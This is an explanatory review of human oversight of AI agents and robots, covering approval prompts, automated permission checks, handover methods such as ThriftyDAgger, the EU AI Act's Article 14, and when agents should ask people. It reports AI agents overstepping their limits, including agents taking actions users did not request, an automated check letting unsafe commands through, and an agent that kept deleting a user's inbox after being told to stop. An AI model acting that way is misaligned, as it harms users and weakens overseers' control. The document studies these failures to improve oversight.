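An experiment outside software development suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people with no software background to supervise a simulated assistant through an 18-action day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that overreached. The whole study took about 11 minutes,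 which leaves little time for fatigue.

A second group saw prompts for only ten actions, chosen by a model, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46% and were no stricter than the people who saw prompts for every action. Some people probably did want the actions they approved. More than 80% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% of one group and 30% of the other let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Still, the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more attentive.

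### What the automated check misses

Anthropic's published figures for the March 2026 version are worse than those from the tester study. The check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder independent test from April. Its 128 requests left the target, scope or risk vague, and things the agent was allowed to change sat right beside things it had to leave alone. Auto mode let 81% of the unsafe actions through. In the branch clean-up tasks, it allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions and blocked 2 of 10 safe ones. When the request concerned a high-impact setting, such as a production queue, it missed 75% of unsafe actions, compared with 88% elsewhere, but blocked 35% of safe ones,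 compared with 9%. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their cases to be ambiguous and Anthropic's came from ordinary work.

The check seems good at detecting dangerous commands but much worse at determining whether the user meant a particular branch. Users know which branches they meant, though they may miss a dangerous option in a long line of code. A vague request therefore calls for a clarifying question about scope more than for another approval prompt.

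Anthropic has strengthened the check since the spring. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, a model graded the sessions.

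Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every command. A reviewer may also know things that aren't in any transcript, such as that the finance team needs a certain branch until Friday.

Having a person click through prompts after the check adds very little, though. In the tester study, people refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Suppose one in a hundred of the production changes that pass the check would do 200 points of damage, an average of 2 points per change, and each review takes 1 point of someone's time. A reviewer who catches 14% of the bad changes prevents an average of 0.28 points of damage per review, less than the time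 it takes, while one who catches 80% prevents 1.6. Human review of such changes is worthwhile if the reviewer knows the system, has the time, and doesn't have to review everything else too.

### What to show the reviewer

Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, notes that the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans instead. Even someone who reads a short command can miss much of what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it removes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the same command appears in an identical prompt but deletes the source code, because of what that project's build file contains.

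A plan shows the reviewer where the work is going while it is still easy to change. "Delete all remote branches older than six months" is easier to judge than the command that does it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but some of those refusals are surely a matter of taste, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. However, the commands may not do what the plan led the user to expect. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they had in mind. An approved plan should therefore limit what later commands can do, but those commands should still be checked.

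A reviewer who checks changes after they are made can see what happened instead of predicting it. About half of the survey respondents (52%) review the result after the agent has finished, while 69% interrupt or redirect it as it works. Experienced Claude Code users also step in more often. Reviewing afterwards works well for edited files under version control, but it is too late for a message that has already been sent.

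Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there. It then produces a short report of which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

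Caper's runs ended in harm on 6.7% of 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could cause harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. On a second set, where the damage was not apparent from the command's text, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching safe tasks. Each system attempted each task once, in an artificial workspace. The approver was a model, so the study didn't test whether people would make better decisions with the same report, though it would give them information that a raw command lacks. The report would help less with deleting remote branches, because Caper can't undo effects outside the workspace. It therefore blocks network access and would report only that the command had tried to reach the server.

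A bare refusal doesn't give the agent a reason, so Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. They also recommend stating whether an action is reversible. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one resource, so that a hasty click permits less.

### Purchases and messages in consumer agents

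Agents that shop and handle email usually stop for approval before spending the user's money or sending a message. When OpenAI launched its web agent Operator in January 2025, Futurism reported that it was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI's current products let users choose how much to approve. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: ask before everything, read freely, take low-risk actions freely, and take all supported actions freely. The standard account-wide setting doesn't offer the last one. For agents that businesses set up, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* specifies human approval by default for any action that can change something, although the agent's builder can alter this.

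Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. When a dot does research in the background, it has read-only access to connected apps and can't send messages, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November, needs a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Meta's Muse works in a similar way, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). A fingerprint proves who approved a purchase and leaves a record in case of a dispute, but the person may have approved it without looking at the total.

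Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites, and recommends one rule for all spending, however the agent pays. It adds that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy, and suggests approving the exact wording and recipients of every email. These rules are sensible, but an instruction in a chat works only if the agent follows it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Software that blocks an action until it is approved is much safer.

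OpenAI also plans to let people approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Such rules can work poorly, as the third group in Yan's experiment shows. These 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who set no rules and saw every action. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who set them blocked less overreach overall than those who set none.

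It isn't clear why. People who had written rules may have assumed that any action their rules let through was fine. Yan also recruited some of this group later and separately, so assignment wasn't fully random. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

### When an agent can stop asking

An agent that repeatedly gets the same approval might reasonably ask less often, but this can be catastrophic if mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves when an agent has to keep asking and when it can ask less and less often.

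In their model, the agent meets one situation after another. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability *μ* of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through *T* steps is the product

P(no catastrophe) = *μ*<sub>1</sub> × *μ*<sub>2</sub> × … × *μ*<sub>*T*</sub>

In most theories of learning, an agent's total score is the sum of its scores at each step, so high scores can make up for a low one. When the total is instead the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, a single zero makes the total zero. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

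The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now, and that the loss of safety is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number.

Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as *T* grows. In that worst case, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

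This is because small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and asks 1,000 questions, and the situations fall into 10,000 equally common groups. In each group one of two actions is completely safe, and the agent learns nothing about the other groups from an answer about one. It therefore has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and half of its guesses are wrong. In the construction behind the proof, with *L* = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

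The agent can ask less often over time if the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. The exact condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if situations don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of answers the policies in the set can produce. In the example above, every group had its own independent answer, so there was no pattern to learn.

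The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of each candidate that would have acted differently. Otherwise, it follows a candidate drawn according to these weights, unless the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. In that case, it asks the mentor first. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking when no earlier situation is close enough limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

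If *n* numbers describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and slower-growing terms, the results are

regret ∝ *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup>

share of steps with a question ∝ *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>

Both shrink towards zero, but the second sometimes does so very slowly. Over a million steps, *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup> is 0.10 when one number describes the situation and 0.72 when ten do. If describing each situation takes many numbers, an agent that follows this algorithm would need a mentor for a very long time.

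A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also do their job well. In the environments it considers, one action can permanently cut off better options, and nobody can reset the agent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help still falls to zero.

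Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in the branch example. Distance has to reflect danger, yet two branches with almost the same name can belong to different people, and Ji and colleagues found that auto mode did badly in such cases. A useful measure of similarity would have to account for who owns the branch and whether the work exists elsewhere. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a person who approves nearly everything will become about as safe as that person. This is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

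### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary coding assistants. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

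Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

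Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could install a stop button and warn staff about automation bias, and still have reviewers who miss six out of seven dangerous actions. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

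## Passing control between robot and person

A robot arm can receive 50 commands a second, too many for a person to approve each one before it runs, as they could with a shell command. People supervising robots and cars instead intervene during operation, either on their own judgement (human-gated control) or when the machine requests help (robot-gated control).

### When the person decides

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets out the best-known human-gated method. It was designed to fix a problem with DAgger, an earlier training method that in effect flips a weighted coin at every time step to decide whether the person's command or the learning policy's command reaches the machine. Steering that works only some of the time feels like lag to drivers, and they may overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has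 sole control until they choose to hand it back.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A person took control from the policy by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. In the final tests, the HG-DAgger policy never hit an obstacle or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that these tests were too short to establish much.

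The main drawback is that the person has to watch the whole time, even if they rarely steer. Kelly and colleagues also warn against using the method where people can't quickly recognise danger and respond. The obstacles in their study were about 30 metres apart. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and turn the wheel covers 7.5 metres at 5 metres per second, but 45 metres at 30 metres per second, which is past the next obstacle.

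### When the robot calls for help

A robot that calls for help has to recognise when it needs it. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the driving policy would disagree with its expert. Their method, SafeDAgger, hands over control when it predicts that

(policy's steering − expert's steering)² > 0.0025

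This is a difference of more than 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose the threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples would count as unsafe. Once trained, the network makes its prediction without consulting the expert.

With this safeguard, even a policy that had only copied demonstrations drove perfectly in a racing simulator, where a rule-based program served as the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. A human expert would need at least one second of warning, and a version that Zhang and Cho trained to predict disagreement one second ahead had similar results.

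However, disagreement with the expert is an unreliable sign of danger. A steering difference that is harmless on an open road can cause a crash beside a wall, and a policy can match the expert by luck in a situation it has never seen. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore also estimates the policy's uncertainty by training several networks on the same examples and measuring how much their proposed actions vary. The networks tend to agree where the examples make the right action clear and to differ where there are few examples.

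Suppose five networks propose moving a gripper by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm. The variance is 0.004, so the average is probably reliable. If they propose −3, 1, 4, 0 and 3 cm, the variance is 6 and the average of 1 cm is unreliable. EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if the variance is below one threshold and the distance between the average action and the expert's action is below another.

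On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement test alone let the policy act in scattered and often dangerous states where it happened to match the expert. The variance test kept it close to familiar states. But *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that using both tests requires the expert to supply an action at every time step, so it saves them little work. Only the variance test can run while the person does something else. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no method for choosing the thresholds, and that some tasks require the robot to pass close to danger even in familiar states.

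### Avoiding rapid switching

With a single threshold, a robot near the limit can call for help, take control back one action later and then call again. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured the burden this puts on the person as

burden = *L* × number of switches + number of actions by the person

Here *L* is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Every takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each come to a burden of 20*L* + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each come to 4*L* + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

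LazyDAgger uses SafeDAgger's predicted disagreement to start a takeover, but uses a stricter threshold to end it. While the person is in control, the software can compare their action with the one the robot would have taken, so it no longer needs a prediction. It returns control only when the actual difference is well below the level that triggered the takeover. This avoids constant switching, just as a thermostat does by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

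The researchers tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. With SafeDAgger's rule, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, with 53 switches and 34 human actions in total. With LazyDAgger's, it succeeded in 8 of 10, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. The longer takeovers got the cloth through the difficult stages. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger put less burden on the person whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action, as it nearly always does for a person. In two of three simulated walking and running tasks, though, its burden was lower only if a switch took longer than about 4 actions in one task and 8 in the other.

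### ThriftyDAgger

LazyDAgger still calls for help on the basis of predicted disagreement. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, replaced this with two measures. Novelty is the variance of the proposed actions across five networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk covers familiar situations that often go wrong, such as lowering a ring over a peg:

risk = 1 − *Q*

*Q* estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state if it continues alone. The software learns *Q* from recorded attempts. At each step, the target for *Q* is 1 if the robot has reached the goal and otherwise 0.9999 times the estimate for the next step, so reaching the goal also raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

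The algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from a person and train the five networks to copy them.
2. Let the robot try the task, and train *Q* on its attempts and the person's.
3. Set the thresholds from a budget, as explained below.
4. Start each attempt with the robot in control. At every step, call the person if novelty or risk is above its calling threshold.
5. While the person is in control, record and carry out their actions. Give the robot the next step if its action would have been close to the person's and risk is below a lower, return threshold.
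6. After each attempt, reset the thresholds, retrain the policy on the person's actions, collect new attempts by the robot and update *Q*.

The budget is the share of time steps at which the user is willing to receive a call. With a budget of 1%, the calling threshold for risk is the value that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed. The novelty threshold is set the same way. Control returns to the robot only when risk is below its median and the difference between the two actions is below its average over the states the person has handled. A company could lower the budget at night, when fewer operators are available.

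Calls can exceed the budget because either measure can trigger one. In the ring task, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%. The budget also doesn't limit how long each takeover lasts.

### Ten steps of a handover

In this invented example, a laundry robot calls for help if novelty is above 0.50 or risk is above 0.60. It gets control back when risk is below 0.30 and its action differs from the person's by less than 0.10.

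| Step | Novelty | Risk | Difference from person | In control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | Robot | Both measures are low |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | – | Robot | Both are still below the calling thresholds |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Person | A sleeve has snagged, and risk is above 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Person | Risk has fallen, but not below 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Person | Risk is low enough, but the actions still differ |
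| 6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Person | Both return tests pass, so the robot gets step 7 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.25 | – | Robot | Both measures are low |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Person | The shirt has an unfamiliar hood, and novelty is above 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Person | Both return tests pass, so the robot gets step 10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | – | Robot | Novelty is back below 0.50 |

If the robot had taken back control as soon as risk fell below 0.60, it would have had to handle the snagged sleeve at step 4 while its chance of success was only about half. Step 9 shows a weakness of the return rule, which doesn't check novelty. If novelty had stayed at 0.55, the robot would have called the person back at step 10.

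### What the user study found

In ThriftyDAgger's user study, ten participants helped three simulated robots place rings on pegs, using each of four methods in turn. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a chime called them. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game.

| Method | Takeovers | Actions by the person | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
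|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two. Watching three robots was tiring, and SafeDAgger interrupted the card game so often that people made little progress. The study was small. The simulator also waited for key presses, so participants never had to intervene quickly.

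The same paper's training results are harder to interpret. After training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot chose when to pass control at least as well as a person. But ThriftyDAgger had also collected more human actions (6,840 against 4,392, including the initial demonstrations), and the extra data may explain some of the gain. In a block-stacking task, it again used more human actions but succeeded 52 times, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger. The evidence that the robot needs both measures is stronger, since removing either one cut its successes on the ring task to 49.

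### Learning when a person would step in

Newer methods try to learn the trigger from people's interventions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) begins with two attempts in which the expert watches and intervenes as in HG-DAgger. It then trains a network to score actions by how likely the expert would be to step in. The expert's action gets a score of −1, and the robot's action in the same situation gets +1 if the two differ too much. A further training step passes these scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can call for help before it makes the mistake. The robot calls when an action scores higher than 95% of its actions in past situations would.

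In a driving simulator, each method had 2,000 expert steps. The adaptive method's policy then completed 82% of test drives alone, close to the expert's 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a small navigation game, the adaptive method reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on counting a step of watching the same as a step of steering. HG-DAgger's expert watched for all 2,000 steps but supplied only about 900 actions, whereas the adaptive method received 1,900. Counting this way is fair if the expert's time is what matters, but it doesn't show that the robot learned more from each action. The experts were also trained networks, which never get distracted. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no tests with people.

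### Letting the robot rescue itself

Many takeovers happen because the robot is stuck, not because it is in danger. UniIntervene, a system from Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, tries to handle these cases without a person. It uses *V*, an estimate of progress from 0 to 1, and checks whether *V* has been rising fast enough over the last eight steps:

stagnation = (1 − *V*) × sum of 0.9<sup>*i*</sup> × (0.005 − rise in *V* at the step *i* steps ago), for *i* from 0 to 7

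Stagnation is about 0.02 if *V* has been flat at 0.3 for eight steps, and about −0.02 if *V* reached 0.3 by rising 0.01 at each step. A learned critic predicts stagnation, and a recovery starts when the prediction is zero or higher, so one bad moment during steady progress is not enough to trigger one. To recover, the system searches its memory for a similar situation from which an earlier attempt recovered, takes the later, better state as its target, and generates eight movements towards it.

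The team added this to a reinforcement-learning method in which people correct a real robot arm during training. Across five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. On the towel task alone, it fell from 49.8% to 24.1%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, given in the abstract as a relative increase of 8.6%. The reduction in human control is more convincing than the rise in success, which is a difference of seven successes in 100 test attempts and could be chance.

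UniIntervene reduces the time people spend steering the robot more than the time they spend watching it. Its published procedure still relies on a person to take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations, and the 14.6% doesn't include time spent watching for such situations. Deng and colleagues also note that a poor estimate of progress can start a recovery too early or too late, and that the memory may not help with new kinds of failure.

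### Sharing control instead of switching

BlenDAgger, from Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, keeps the robot involved during a takeover. The person decides when to step in, but the arm carries out a mixture:

command = (1 − *α*) × person's command + *α* × robot's command

If the person steers 4 cm left, the robot's policy would move 2 cm right, and *α* is 0.25, the arm moves 2.5 cm left. The robot's share, *α*, is the product of two numbers, one based on how similar the commands are and one on how familiar the situation is to the policy. Each has the form

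1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*w* − *M* − 0.5)))

where *w* is the similarity or the familiarity, and *M* is how hard the person pushes the controller, from 0 to 1. If both values of *w* are 0.9 and the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, the robot's share is 78%. A full push reduces it to almost nothing. The software smooths the change over several time steps so that the person can adjust.

Smith and colleagues compared policies trained on data from BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger, with two of the authors as operators. After five rounds of corrections, the BlenDAgger policy put a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds into a bag in 50%, compared with 15%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. With BlenDAgger, the arm's commands also changed less abruptly at the start and end of takeovers, and its movements stayed closer to those in the training data.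 They suggest that both may have helped.

Fourteen novices also tried the two methods. With BlenDAgger, they finished sooner and intervened for fewer steps, but they didn't find it less work or notice smoother movement. Policies trained on the novices' corrections improved much less than those trained on the experts'.

Sharing control could be dangerous if the robot resisted a person trying to stop it. In a simulated coffee task, the arm's motion took 0.20 seconds to closely match the operator's command when the share of control changed, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger and 1.15 seconds with a fixed half-and-half mixture. The fixed mixture still trained a better policy than HG-DAgger in that task, so most of the learning benefit seems to come from mixing the commands at all. Changing the share matters more for letting the person regain control quickly.

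### A robot that is confidently wrong

No robot-gated method helps if its trigger doesn't detect the problem. Both of LazyDAgger's failures on the cloth happened because the robot didn't call for help even though its action was far from the person's. An ensemble can fail in the same way because its networks learn from the same examples. If every demonstration used shirts with soft collars, all five networks may agree on a fold that creases a stiff collar.

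Estimating risk covers some of these cases, but the estimate also comes from past attempts. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a car ahead turned suddenly and the ensemble's variance gave no warning, though the human supervisor saw the need to step in. Watching for stalled progress would catch a robot that keeps tugging at a sleeve, but not one that neatly folds the wrong garment, unless the progress estimate accounts for the instruction. Some checks should therefore not depend on the robot's confidence. A person could inspect a random sample of its work, much as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm consults its mentor at random times.

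### A person who has lost track

An operator called away from a card game to help a robot sees it holding a ring, but hasn't seen how it got there. Hoque and colleagues count the time needed to understand the situation as part of the burden of a switch, and argue that frequent switching makes it harder for operators to give useful help. They didn't measure how well their operators understood what was happening. Their method also assumes that the robot can pause while it waits.

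That assumption is reasonable for cloth on a table. A car in traffic can't freeze, so it has to warn the person early enough for them to look up, understand the road and take the wheel. If that takes five seconds, a prediction one second ahead comes too late, and the car needs a safe manoeuvre it can carry out alone. Human-gated control doesn't remove the problem, because someone who has watched a robot work perfectly for an hour may no longer be paying attention.

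Handing control back to the robot can also go wrong. In HG-DAgger, the person has to guess whether the robot will cope with what comes next. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger instead compare the person's action with the robot's, so they can return control when a confused person makes the same mistake as the robot.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A doubt threshold that suits a beginner robot can be wrong for a skilled one. Kelly and colleagues recorded the policy's doubt each time the driver took over, then set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, because the later policies were more like the finished one. In simulation, the finished policy crashed 12 times as often when it started in situations where its doubt was above the threshold as when its doubt was below it.

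Cai and colleagues found that an ensemble with a fixed threshold kept triggering requests for help on a curve that the policy could already handle. They make a similar criticism of ThriftyDAgger. It resets its thresholds after every attempt, but the problem is that its budget for calls for help stays the same. If a robot would fail in 5% of situations at first and in 0.1% after training, calling for help in 1% of situations would miss at least four fifths of the failures at the start, and at least nine tenths of the calls would be unnecessary by the end. Cai and colleagues' method also sets its threshold from a fixed percentage, so its requests presumably become less frequent because takeovers get shorter and the robot meets fewer situations like its old mistakes.

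An operator can detect unnecessary calls for help by checking how often the robot's proposed action matched what the person then did. Missed calls are harder to find because they leave no record of a takeover. To estimate how many there were, someone has to review periods when the robot worked without asking for help.

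## One person supervising many agents

Two coding agents work for the same person. The first is preparing a report of daily sales and needs to know which time zone sets the start and end of a day. The second is writing a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped work, and whichever question the person reads second has to wait. Most of the rules described so far let each agent decide by itself whether to ask, which is fine while questions are rare. When several agents share one person, every question also delays the others in the queue, and an agent can't work out that delay from its own task.

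### Searching, asking and waiting

The example comes from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an October 2026 paper by Hanzhao Wang, Shengjie Liu and Zhengchao Wang. In their model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact that it needs to finish. In each period, it can search existing records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on searching or working in the meantime. The person is free in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. A central controller tries to minimise the total of four costs:

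- *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- *κ* for each question sent, because the notification interrupts the person
- *η* for each answer, because answering takes the person's time

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and *α* the probability that a single search then finds it. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

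*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

This usually falls with each failure, since a failed search is some evidence that the fact isn't there.

Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the person from answering, which is worth *η*. It also avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods, with a penalty of *w* per period.

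In the paper's example, *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1, *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, so a success saves 3. The first search has a 30% chance of success and is worth 0.9. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success and is worth 0.13, still more than *c*. After a fifth failure, another search is worth only 0.07, so the agent should stop searching and wait.

How long the agent should search before sending the question depends on *κ*. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if *κ* is 3, after three if *κ* is 8, and after six if *κ* is 60. When *κ* is 60, it searches longer than it would with a question already pending, because a successful search would still spare the person the interruption.

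### When asking more is cheaper

As explained in the first section, having other work can make an agent ask sooner. The table quantifies this by giving the average total cost of each first move, calculated from the paper's formulas. The calculations use *w* = *κ* = *η* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *a* = *p* = 0.5, and assume that a single search always finds the fact if the records contain it.

| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
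|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, and asking ends the search | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The extra work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because the agent still has to do it after a successful search. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because if the person answers straight away, the agent does the work in the same period and loses no time. Asking therefore replaces searching as the lower-cost first move, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

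In the first two rows, the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. In some products, an agent has to stop searching once it asks. Asking first then costs 4.00, as the last row shows, so the agent should search first, and the person has to answer only half the time.

Letting the agent withdraw its question thus leads to more answers but a lower total cost. Finishing the task sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05, while the person's extra interruptions add 0.50 and the extra answering adds 0.25. The net saving is only 0.05 and depends on the designer having valued the person's time correctly. If the true cost of an interruption were 1.2 instead of 1, the extra questions would no longer be worth asking.

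One effect is more common than the other. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, an additional unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of settings. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting but raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of them. Either way, a team that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could prefer agents with higher total costs.

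### Which question to answer first

Suppose three agents handle purchases for one manager, who is always free but answers one question per period. The agents have no other work. Sending a question costs 0.05, answering it costs another 0.05, and a search costs 0.01.

| Purchase | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
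| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If there are only two purchases, A and B, the manager should answer A's question while B's agent searches. The first period then costs 5.11 (5 for the delay, 0.10 for the question and its answer, and 0.01 for the search). B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then needs the manager, which costs 1.10. The average total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. Answering B's question while A's agent searches is slightly worse, at 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135.

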